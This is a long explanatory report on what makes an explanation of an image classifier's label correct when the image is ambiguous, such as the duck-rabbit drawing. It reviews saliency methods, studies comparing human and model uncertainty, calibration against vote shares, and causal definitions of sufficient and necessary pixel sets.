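# What counts as a correct explanation when an image classifier labels an ambiguous object

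## Ambiguous images, classifiers and explanations: the basic ideas

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of an animal's head. Viewers who take the two long shapes at its side for a bill see a duck, and viewers who take them for ears see a rabbit facing the other way. A German humour magazine printed the earliest known version in 1892, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow brought it into the study of perception a few years later. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, so it must give the drawing a single label. Someone who wants to know why it chose "duck" can apply an explanation method. Most such methods produce an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the model's output.

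A saliency map may not help much with the duck-rabbit drawing. *Do you see what I see?* (Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues, 2025) begins with this case. The duck and the rabbit share the same pixels, so a map for "duck" and a map for "rabbit" could look the same. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) had made a similar point about ordinary photographs. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one picture can be nearly identical, because a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the model uses them. If one map fits two incompatible labels equally well, it is hard to see how it explains either.

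### From pixels to a confidence

Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe such a network as a very large collection of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength, that maps tens of thousands of pixel values to a set of categories. The categories are usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 validation photographs for testing. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs match the labels.

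The last layer computes one number for each class, the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, the sum runs over all classes, and $p_k$ is the model's confidence in class $k$. The classifier outputs the class with the highest confidence.

A classifier with only two classes might give a drawing scores of 3.0 for duck and 2.9 for rabbit. Since $e^{3.0}$ is about 20.09 and $e^{2.9}$ about 18.17, the confidences are 52.5% and 47.5%. We call a decision close when the two highest class scores are nearly equal, as they are here, whatever people see in the picture. The classifier still outputs only the label "duck", as it would if rabbit had scored −3.

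Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 13.0 and 12.9 would also give 52.5% and 47.5%, so the confidences alone do not show whether both scores were high or both low. A close decision also does not always produce a near-even split. If there were 998 other classes, all scoring zero, the original duck and rabbit scores would give 1.9% and 1.8%.

ImageNet has no plain duck class, so an ImageNet classifier's score for "duck" has to be built from other classes. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" to represent duck and three other classes to represent rabbit. They averaged the confidences within each group and rescaled the two averages to sum to one. A map for "drake" and a map for their combined duck category would explain different quantities.

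Here, an image is ambiguous if informed people give, or could defend, more than one label for it. A classifier's confidence can't be read as the chance that its label is right for such an image, because that reading assumes a single right label. People tend to read confidence this way: *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who sees 90% beside a malignant finding and relaxes the follow-up. In practice, an ambiguous image is not always a close decision for a classifier. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that on about half of one set of small photographs, the human labellers disagreed while all eight classifiers agreed.

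### Where the ambiguity comes from

The duck-rabbit is a single shape that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A picture of a duck beside a rabbit also supports both labels, but because it contains both animals, and at least some models respond to this difference. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, tested five multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. When asked how many objects the image contained, all five answered "1" for the duck-rabbit and "2" for the side-by-side pictures. The researchers also asked the models to list every animal in the image. For the model they report in most detail, answers naming several animals had a combined probability of at least 98% for side-by-side pictures, compared with roughly 10% for generated duck-rabbit-like images at their most ambiguous angle.

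The same experiments are relevant to the worry about identical maps. Rotating the drawing slightly switched the favoured answer from duck to rabbit. A red circle near the beak made the duck answer more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made the rabbit answer more likely. The two readings may therefore depend on somewhat different parts of the outline, and a fine enough map could in principle separate them. However, these models are not classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and their response to a red circle is only indirect evidence of which pixels matter without one.

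Multiple objects in one picture are a far more common source of ambiguity than optical illusions. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set and judged that 33.3% of the images deserve several labels. This figure includes images of single objects with more than one valid label, such as a cardigan made of wool. The original label often reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph rather than its contents. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a picture of a desk, labelled "computer mouse", that also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes.

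Other pictures show one object on the border between categories. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) named their paper *When does dough become a bagel?* after a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was officially labelled "dough" but which a model labelled "bagel". They reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by one strong model and judged that in 298 cases the model was right, the matter was unclear, or the official label was wrong or problematic. Volkov and colleagues met the same difficulty with toy guns, which are toys and, in some sense, guns. Hu and colleagues generated halfway images by blending the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit". Many of these are hybrids of two animals, so they belong here more than with the classic drawing.

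Sometimes a picture lacks the detail needed to tell what it shows. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows tiny photographs that labellers disagree about because of the size or quality of the image. Even trained experts often disagree about which type of built or natural area the paper's satellite images show, because both the images and the categories are ambiguous.

Sometimes the picture is clear and the ambiguity comes from the list of labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", although the photographs in each pair show the same kind of thing. Kisel and colleagues ran a strong model on the training images labelled "laptop", and it chose "laptop" for 35.8% of them and "notebook" for 44.6%. "Sports car" and "car wheel" overlap differently, because nearly every photograph of a car contains a wheel.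 If a model does separate laptops from notebooks, it has probably picked up an accidental difference in the training photographs, and a faithful explanation would have to include that difference.

Not every hard or mislabelled picture is ambiguous. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original ImageNet labels were plainly wrong. One label named a Saharan horned viper, but the snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. They identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so there was a single right answer, though most people could not have told it from the picture.

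Adversarial examples also differ from ambiguous images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a particular model gives a wrong answer. The problem lies in how that model responds to the image, and people generally still agree about what the picture shows. However, Hu and colleagues point to research in which some adversarial images also influenced human viewers under brief or controlled viewing. An ambiguous image has two defensible labels, regardless of whether anyone has altered it or how a model classifies it.

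### How the main explanation methods work

The simplest saliency maps use gradients to show, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a weakness of this method. Where a unit in the network has stopped responding to further change, the gradient is zero, so the map shows an input that mattered as unimportant.

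Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a reference image, often plain black, and moving in small steps to the actual picture. The value for each pixel is its change from the reference multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

$x$ is the picture, $x'$ the reference image and $S_c$ the score of the class in question. The values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the reference image's score. The first factor matters a lot for a line drawing. With a black reference image, pure black ink matches the reference, so the first factor is zero there, and the lines of the duck-rabbit get no credit while the white paper gets all of it. A white reference image reverses this.

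Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks, uses the network's internal feature maps, which are small grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. It weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The grids are coarse, so on a compact drawing the highlighted area may well cover bill, ears and eye together.

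LIME and SHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. According to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), both divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, and give each patch a score. LIME repeatedly hides a random selection of patches and records the model's output, then fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the patch scores shown in the map. SHAP scores each patch by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in output when the patch is added to those already visible, taken over every order in which the patches could be added. In practice, SHAP estimates this average from a sample.

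Simpler masking methods cover one region at a time, or search for the region whose removal changes the output most. Every method that hides pixels must replace them with a masking value, such as black, blur, or part of another image. Two stricter notions also rely on masking. A sufficient set is a minimal set of pixels that yields the original label when everything else is masked, and a necessary set is a minimal set whose masking changes the label.

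Prototype methods explain a label by matching parts of the picture to typical parts that the network learned from training images. Concept methods look for a recurring feature, such as stripes, and estimate how much it matters for a class. One of them, ACE, cuts up many images of a class, groups similar pieces and scores the groups. Newen and colleagues tried both kinds of method on generated pictures that merge two animals. These pictures are ambiguous, but the evidence comes from only a handful of examples. For the class "eagle", the prototype method PIP-Net marked cheetah fur as well as eagle feathers. For the class "bird", ACE picked out dots on a wing and a patch with no evident meaning. It missed where the animal was looking, which Newen and colleagues think helps tell the two animals apart.

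### What "correct" could mean

Part of the difficulty is that "explanation" has several meanings. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's name for such words. They imagine a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know what the manoeuvre was for, and a court wants to know who is responsible, so an answer that satisfies the court may be useless to the developer.

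*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three questions about an image classifier's label, "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may explain why the classifier chose husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it chose dog over cat. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong only relative to a question, so this report's first standard is whether an explanation fits the question asked.

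An explanation is right or wrong only relative to a question. For the duck-rabbit image, pointing to the eye and the outline of the head might answer "Why an animal rather than a teapot?" but not "Why a duck rather than a rabbit?"

An explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computed, and on its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), which deals with text models, defines plausibility as resemblance to human reasoning. Some researchers use plausibility to judge whether an explanation is valid. In *Greybox XAI* (2022), an explanation of "rabbit" is valid if it contains features an expert would cite, such as big droopy ears, and colour does not qualify. This standard is sensible for a teaching aid but awkward for explaining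 a model, since a model that relied on colour could never receive a valid explanation.

Explanations of medical image classifiers can have either of the two properties without the other. Gilpin and colleagues describe a map that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer scan. No doctor would accept the name as a reason for a diagnosis, yet the map correctly shows what the model relied on, and the fault lies in the model. (The terms are not settled. Gilpin and colleagues discuss this case under "accuracy" and use "faithfulness" for how completely an explanation describes the model.) *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the reverse case in breast MRI, where a heatmap may highlight a lesion convincingly although altering that region barely changes the prediction.

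Looking at a saliency map does not reveal whether it represents the network correctly. Molnar gives the example of a photograph of a dog with a book, which a network labelled "greyhound" with 35% confidence. Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. The network may have used the book, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented the network. Molnar writes, "We do not have a ground truth for the explanations."

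### Why a disputed label makes checking harder

Researchers often work around this by checking whether the map covers the object that the label names. Elisha and colleagues list several such scores, which compare a map with a box or outline that people have drawn. A recent example is *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), which measures faithfulness by masking parts of the picture in order of their attribution, and separately measures how far each map overlaps with annotated structures. Overlap is a test of plausibility, but it works as a rough check on faithfulness when everyone agrees that the picture shows a dog, the model answers "dog", and nothing else in the scene is likely to be a clue.

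Those conditions don't hold when the label is disputed. The outline of the duck is also the outline of the rabbit, so a map that covers it gets a perfect score for either answer, even if someone computed it for the wrong class by mistake. The same is true of a lump that could be labelled dough or bagel, and a machine that could be labelled laptop or notebook. Pictures with several objects are easier to test because annotators can draw a separate box for each label, as Volkov and colleagues did. A tester can then check that the map for "computer mouse" covers the mouse, but this doesn't explain why the classifier chose "computer mouse" over "keyboard".

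When detail is missing, the deciding evidence may lie outside the object. Vasudevan and colleagues had to judge whether their model was right to label a yellow car a taxi, when only the car's colour suggested it was one. They recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city from it, and found pictures of that city's taxis that matched the car. A map that highlighted the bridge would do badly on any test of overlap with the car, although the bridge allowed the human experts to settle the label.

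## Do classifiers find the same images ambiguous as people do?

When people disagree about an image, an explanation of a classifier's decision is harder to check, but the classifier may not have been near a tie. Suppose it gives the duck-rabbit a far higher score for duck than for anything else. A map that marks only duck-like features could then be faithful to the model even though it leaves out the rabbit. Conversely, a photograph that everyone calls a cat may be a close decision for a particular network. To study explanations of close decisions, researchers first have to find out how often the images that divide people are also close for the model.

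### Votes and confidences on ordinary photographs

Measuring the human side takes many labels per image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 people's labels for each of 10,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck. FER+ is a similar collection for facial expressions, in which up to ten people assigned each face one of eight emotions. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight networks for each task and compared their outputs with the votes. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

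$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, and $p_i$ is the share of people's votes for label $i$ or a model's confidence in that label. A unanimous vote gives 0 and an even spread over all the labels gives 1.

They also sorted the test images by whether the people were unanimous and whether the eight models were:

| | All eight models agree | Models disagree |
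|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, people unanimous | 33.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10H, people divided | 50.4% | 13.9% |
| FER+, people unanimous | 22.8% | 5.2% |
| FER+, people divided | 33.5% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi describe the 50.4% and 33.5% as images with several "valid" human labels on which the models converge, but they count a label as valid if even one person chose it. By that standard, 64.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 72.0% of the FER+ images have more than one valid label.

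One dissenting vote in 51 is weak evidence of ambiguity. The average entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes is 0.075, about what an image gets if two of 51 people choose the same minority label. Some minority votes are probably mistakes. Only eight of the 5,044 images in the 50.4% group had an official label that most of the models missed. If an ambiguous image needs a second label that an informed person could defend, far fewer than 64.4% of CIFAR-10H images must be ambiguous, though Singh and Pakrashi give no count for a stricter threshold. The FER+ result is harder to dismiss. The average entropy there is 0.247, roughly what two dissenting votes in ten would produce, and all eight models still agreed on nearly half of the faces people disagreed about.

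Agreement between models is also a crude measure, because eight networks could all choose "cat" by a narrow margin. Singh and Pakrashi therefore correlated each model's uncertainty with the entropy of the human votes, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Discarding low-confidence images removed little of the human disagreement. The models' average confidence was above 95% on 84% of the CIFAR-10H images, and the average vote entropy of those images was still 0.057.

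Singh and Pakrashi link the better match on FER+ to the training labels, since the FER+ models learned from majority votes and the CIFAR-10H models from single labels. That may be why, but people also disagree much more about the FER+ faces than about the CIFAR-10H images, so there is more disagreement for a model's uncertainty to match.

An earlier comparison gave similar figures. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) tested six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. The highest correlation with human uncertainty was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on a set of photographs with added noise. They found no significant correlation on a third set, CIFAR-N, though that set has only about four to six human judgments per image.

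Part of the gap may come from noise in the human measure. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, chose unclear video frames and asked people how likely each was to show an event such as a wedding. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.673. When five of the raters repeated part of the task five months later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at only 0.788. Pooling 51 votes gives a steadier measure than one person's rating, but many CIFAR-10H images differ by only a vote or two, so their order is largely chance. The low correlations therefore probably understate how well model uncertainty follows real ambiguity. Even so, all eight models agreed on 78% of the CIFAR-10H images with a divided vote, compared with 93% of those with a unanimous one, so agreement among models is weak evidence that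 people would agree.

### From duck to rabbit in small steps

Photographs don't allow an experimenter to adjust how ambiguous a picture is. Hu and colleagues generated their duck-rabbit images for this purpose. They began with the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" and used the model CLIP to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then mixed the two lists:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{duck}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

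Hu and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures from the mixtures. The generator receives the plain duck phrase when $\alpha = 0$ and the plain rabbit phrase when $\alpha = 1$. They made 300 pictures, using five values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings of the guidance scale (which controls how strongly the generator follows the text) and ten random starting points for each combination.

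Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and then had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same pictures. A classifier doesn't make a two-way choice, so the researchers drew a random answer for each picture, using the rescaled rabbit probability described earlier. They repeated this 19 times to imitate 19 participants. For each real or simulated participant, they fitted a psychometric curve, which relates the proportion of "rabbit" answers to the mixture:

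$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha) = \lambda + (1-2\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\beta(\alpha-\text{PSE})]}$$

PSE is the point of subjective equality, the mixture at which "duck" and "rabbit" answers are equally common. $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises there. $\lambda$ allows for answers that don't depend on the picture, such as slips, by keeping the curve away from 0 and 1.

People's average PSE was between 0.469 and 0.494, depending on the guidance scale. The classifiers' PSEs ran from 0.362 to 0.464, and each classifier's was below the human one at every guidance setting. A lower PSE means that less rabbit in the mixture is enough for an even split, so the classifiers leaned towards rabbit. For seven of the eight, the curve was also steeper than the human curve at every setting. The exception was AlexNet, the oldest network, whose curve was flatter than people's at three of the six settings.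 (The exact slopes need some caution, because many of the published estimates lie outside their own confidence intervals.)

At a guidance scale of 7.5, people and the widely used classifier ResNet-50 were evenly split on different images, with a PSE of 0.480 for people and 0.419 for ResNet-50. If we put the average estimates into the formula and set $\lambda$ to zero, ResNet-50 would answer "rabbit" about 87% of the time at the mixture where people are evenly split, and people would answer "rabbit" about 17% of the time at the mixture where ResNet-50 is evenly split.

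The classifiers could recognise the animals in pictures generated from one unmixed phrase. Seven sorted all 120 test pictures correctly, and AlexNet missed one. In a second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the midpoint than most classifiers, but the classifiers' shifts were smaller and AlexNet leaned towards elephant. The size of the shift evidently depends on the pair of animals.

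Hu and colleagues measure bias as the distance of the PSE from 0.5, which is halfway between two lists of numbers. The generator may not turn that midpoint into a picture that is half duck and half rabbit, so people's answers aren't more correct just because they were nearer to 0.5. The gap between people and classifiers is more informative, because it would remain if the midpoint were elsewhere.

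The experiment also doesn't show which individual pictures were close decisions. Each point on a curve combines ten pictures, so a 50% result could come from five pictures confidently labeled duck and five confidently labeled rabbit. The rescaled probability covers only five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a classifier could split evenly between duck and rabbit while giving its highest score to another class.

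### Pictures from a classifier's own boundary

Researchers can also start with a classifier's close decisions and ask whether people are divided on the same images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits for which a classifier had more than 40% confidence in each of two digits, such as 3 and 7. They produced about as many images by a second method, but these were not close decisions, because two classifiers gave different digits, each with more than 90% confidence.

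They showed nearly 20,000 of these images to 246 people, and for about half of the images the answers were unanimous or nearly so. But each image got only about six answers. Even if one person in five would read a digit differently, six people would all agree about a quarter of the time.

Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if each intended digit received at least 10% of people's answers and the two together received at least 80%. Images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed succeeded more often than images on which one classifier was undecided. Success also depended on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images aimed between 1 and 7 succeeded, but under 3% of those aimed between 1 and 8 did. A classifier may have a boundary between 1 and 8 even though few people find the images near it ambiguous.

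One network's uncertainty about these digits had a rank correlation of 0.08 with people's before Wei and colleagues trained it further on human answers, and 0.74 afterward. Mendes and colleagues obtained smaller gains by training on vote shares instead of single labels, reaching 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and 0.47 on the noisy photographs. A network can therefore learn a good deal about which images people disagree on. But the retrained network is a different model, so an explanation of its decisions does not explain the original network's.

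### Models that answer in words

Multimodal language models could reply that a picture shows both a duck and a rabbit, but Takatsuki and colleagues found that they usually name only one. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question made "rabbit" more likely, but had almost no effect when the picture showed only a duck. The hints seem to influence the choice between readings that the image already supports. The tests mainly used small, older models from one family, LLaVA, so newer systems may answer differently.

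A model that gives a one-sided answer may still have represented both readings. Takatsuki and colleagues examined the internal units in one of the models that each correspond to a patch of the picture. Some carried information linked to "bird" and others information linked to "rabbit". When they set one group to zero, the probability that the model would name the corresponding animal fell almost to nothing.

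Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, collected 40 descriptions of each of 83 ambiguous pictures from another LLaVA model. For ten pictures, the model almost never committed to a reading when asked "What is in this image?" It might describe a cube without saying whether it was seen from above or below. When the question offered two options, the model chose one for each picture. Its answers split 70/30 or more unevenly for seven of the pictures and near 50/50 for the other three, all drawings of cubes. Its answers to the neutral question had not shown this difference.

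Agate also searched the part of the model that processes the image for features typical of each reading. Features for both readings were active in 50 of 69 pictures, including all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, although the model almost always described those as a duck. The test for "active" was lenient, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. A rabbit feature counted if it exceeded its median level on pictures of plain ducks, so about half of those pictures would pass too. Better evidence for the duck-rabbit comes from artificially strengthening the rabbit features, which changed a third of the descriptions to "rabbit". The same procedure never produced a committed answer for drawings that can be seen as either a young or an old woman.

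An ordinary classifier's scores show how much support there was for the label it didn't choose. A single answer from a model that responds in words may hide that support, and an explanation of why the model answered "duck" has to specify the question it was asked.

### Calibrating confidence against votes

If a classifier's confidence matched how people vote on an image's label, it might reveal which images divide people. A model is usually called well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence. Tao and colleagues adapt this idea to images without a single right label by drawing the "true" label at random from people's votes. If 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% a dog, the right confidence for "cat" is 70%.

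Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides every class score by the same number $T$ before the softmax. Researchers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images, usually with majority labels. An image that 70% of annotators call a cat then counts simply as a cat, which favours a lower $T$ and so higher confidence. In a small artificial example by Tao and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the underlying label distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%.

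On CIFAR-10H, fitting ResNet-50's temperature $T$ to majority labels gave $T = 2.03$ and left a calibration error of 4.3% against the votes. Fitting it to the vote shares gave $T = 3.18$ and an error of 1.5%. If a two-class model's scores differed by 4, its confidence would be 98% without correction, 88% with $T = 2.03$ and 78% with $T = 3.18$.

A network can become better calibrated without identifying the images people disagree about. Tao and colleagues reached an error of 1.6% without using the votes. They softened the majority label of every image by the same amount, based on the network's average confidence, so their procedure contained no information about which images people dispute. A method that chose a separate $T$ for each image from the network's own scores did no better than ordinary temperature scaling. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*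 (2026) reports the same limit, apparently for text. Uniform smoothing could match the overall distribution of labels, but no amount of it recovered which items were more uncertain.

If 70% of viewers say "duck" and 30% say "rabbit", the percentages describe the viewers rather than the drawing, which makes vote shares an odd kind of ground truth.

### Choosing images to test explanations on

Researchers can't identify the images a model was undecided about from human labels alone. A researcher who picked CIFAR-10H images because people disagreed on the label would mostly be explaining decisions on which eight different networks agreed. If two explanation methods then gave different maps, the researcher couldn't assume that a near-tie in the model was the cause. Images designed to look ambiguous, such as the merged animals that Newen and colleagues used, have the same problem until someone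 checks the model's scores. Selecting by the model's scores alone has the opposite problem, since it can fill a test set with digits that nobody has trouble reading.

A study of explanations for ambiguous images should therefore report both measures for each image. For people, it should give the number of voters and each label's share of the votes, so that readers can tell one dissenter in 51 from an even split. For the model, it should give the two highest-scoring classes and the gap between their scores, taken from the network that the study explains rather than from a group of similar ones. The gap is a better guide than confidence because temperature scaling changes confidence but not which of two images has the larger gap. Raw gaps from different networks may not be comparable, though, since one network's scores can be more spread out than another's.

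A map that shows only the duck is easier to interpret when we know both how divided people are and how far apart the model's scores are. If people are divided but the model scores "duck" far above "rabbit", the map may be accurate. If the scores are nearly equal, the map leaves out that "rabbit" scored almost as high.

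## Formal definitions: which pixels suffice for the decision, and which it needs

Suppose people disagree about whether a drawing shows a duck or a rabbit, and a classifier scores "duck" just above "rabbit". Overlap with the animal's outline can't show whether an explanation of "duck" is correct. The most exact standard in the literature formally defines sufficient and necessary sets of pixels, and relies on experiments with the classifier rather than on what people see. It comes from work on causality by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Halpern and Hana Chockler later applied to images. Nearly all the experiments used ordinary photographs not selected for ambiguity, so most conclusions about the duck-rabbit have to be inferred from them.

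### Pixels as causes

The theory of actual causality deals with what caused a particular event, such as the classification of one picture. Its simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, repeat a well-known case in which this test gives the wrong answer. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Halpern's definition handles this by letting us hold some facts fixed while we change others. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. A cause must also be minimal, meaning it has no superfluous parts.

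Classifiers are a simpler case. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if a masking value replaces it. Another variable is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked picture the same label as the whole picture, and 0 otherwise. Masking a pixel is an intervention, the term in causal theory for setting a variable from outside and observing the result. Since masking one pixel doesn't alter the others, nothing in the picture corresponds to Billy's rock, and the simple test is enough. Like LIME and SHAP, the method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

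### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Let $P$ be all the pixels of an image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same image with only the pixels in the set $S$ visible and the masking value everywhere else. If $N$ is the classifier, $S$ is a sufficient set when

$$N(x_S) = N(x)$$

and no smaller set inside $S$ has this property. $S$ is a necessary set when

$$N(x_{P\setminus S}) \neq N(x)$$

so that hiding $S$ alone changes the label, and no smaller set inside $S$ would do. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, had already defined an explanation as a sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, added complete sets, which produce the label alone and remove it when hidden, and contain no smaller set that does both.

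Suppose a drawing has three parts, a bill, an eye and an outline, and a classifier labels it "duck" if the bill is visible or if the eye and the outline both are. The sufficient sets are the bill alone and the eye with the outline. Removing the label requires hiding the bill and one of the other parts, so the necessary sets are the bill with the eye and the bill with the outline. Both are also complete, because each contains the bill. "Necessary" means only that hiding the whole set removes the label. The word is slightly misleading because no single part is indispensable.

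Responsibility turns these sets into a score for each pixel:

$$r(p) = \frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest sufficient set that contains } p}$$

A pixel that belongs to no sufficient set has a responsibility of 0. If we treat each part of the imaginary drawing as one pixel, the bill has a responsibility of 1, and the eye and the outline have 1/2 each.

### How ReX finds a set

A 224 by 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels and $2^{50176}$ possible sets of pixels. Even checking one proposed set is hard. We can test whether it produces the label by running the classifier once, but to show that it is minimal, we have to rule out every smaller set inside it. Removing each pixel in turn isn't enough, because the label might change whenever a single pixel is removed but stay the same when fifty are removed together.

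Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) proved in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that this checking problem is co-NP-complete. Given a smaller set that works, one can quickly verify that the proposed set is not minimal, but no known method quickly confirms that no smaller set works, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Kelly and Chockler proved the same for necessary and complete sets, so practical tools have to approximate.

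ReX, a tool built by Chockler, Kelly and their colleagues, first cuts the picture at random into four rectangles. It tests every combination of visible rectangles and records which ones keep the label. If the label requires both left-hand rectangles, each gets a responsibility of 1/2, and if one rectangle is enough on its own, it gets 1. The published pseudocode counts masked rectangles instead of visible ones, which doesn't always give the same number. ReX then cuts each useful rectangle into four again. When two rectangles work only together, it keeps one fully visible while it subdivides the other. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.

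If the important object is in the middle of the picture, all four rectangles from a single starting cut may contain a piece of it and score the same. ReX therefore repeats the procedure from 20 random cuts and averages the results into a responsibility map. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and a photograph takes about six seconds with ResNet50.

ReX builds a sufficient set by starting with a fully masked picture and restoring pixels in order of responsibility until the original label appears. Sun and colleagues used the same procedure in an earlier tool, DeepCover, which ranked pixels by comparing 2,000 randomly masked copies of the picture. They explain that the resulting set may not be minimal, because a pixel restored early can become redundant once later ones are visible. The set is certain to produce the label, since the tool has just run the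 classifier on exactly those pixels.

This stopping rule tends to produce a set of pixels on which the classifier's top labels are nearly tied, even if its decision on the whole photograph was clear-cut. Some other label was ahead just before the tool restored the last pixel, and one pixel rarely changes the scores by much.

### Why a few more pixels can change the label

Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph of a ladybug that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of its pixels is enough for that label, but restoring a few more changes the label to "eft", a young newt. They give the number of extra pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, both less than 0.05% of the image. Restoring the whole photograph changes the label back to "ladybug".

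A classifier is monotonic if showing it more of a picture never changes the label it gave a smaller part. ResNet50 is evidently not monotonic. The label depends on which score is highest, so extra pixels can change it even if they support the original class. Suppose the small set scores 2.0 for ladybug and 1.9 for eft, and the extra pixels raise these to 2.1 and 2.2. The ladybug score has risen, but the label is now "eft". ReX stops as soon as "ladybug" has the highest score, so its lead in the small set was probably narrow.

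If a classifier is monotonic, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If they shared none, we could hide the necessary set while the whole sufficient set stayed visible, and the label would have to both remain and disappear. Without monotonicity this argument fails, and Kelly and Chockler give the ladybug as a case where the two sets need not overlap. Two tools could then both be right while marking separate parts of the same photograph, one showing pixels that produce the label and the other showing pixels whose removal destroys it.

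One remedy is to demand that a set keep the label whichever other pixels of the photograph are visible. The small ladybug set fails this test because of the eft. A set that passes it overlaps every necessary set, and it must contain an ordinary sufficient set, so it may be a good deal larger. (Kelly and Chockler's lemma has this containment the other way round. But a set that works alongside every combination of other pixels also works with no other pixels.)

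Logic-based definitions are stricter and require the label to stay the same whatever values the other pixels take, including colours that appear in neither the photograph nor the mask. This guarantee is practical to compute only for simpler models, such as monotonic or linear ones. In the ReX paper, Chockler and colleagues also argue that such explanations are much less intuitive for images.

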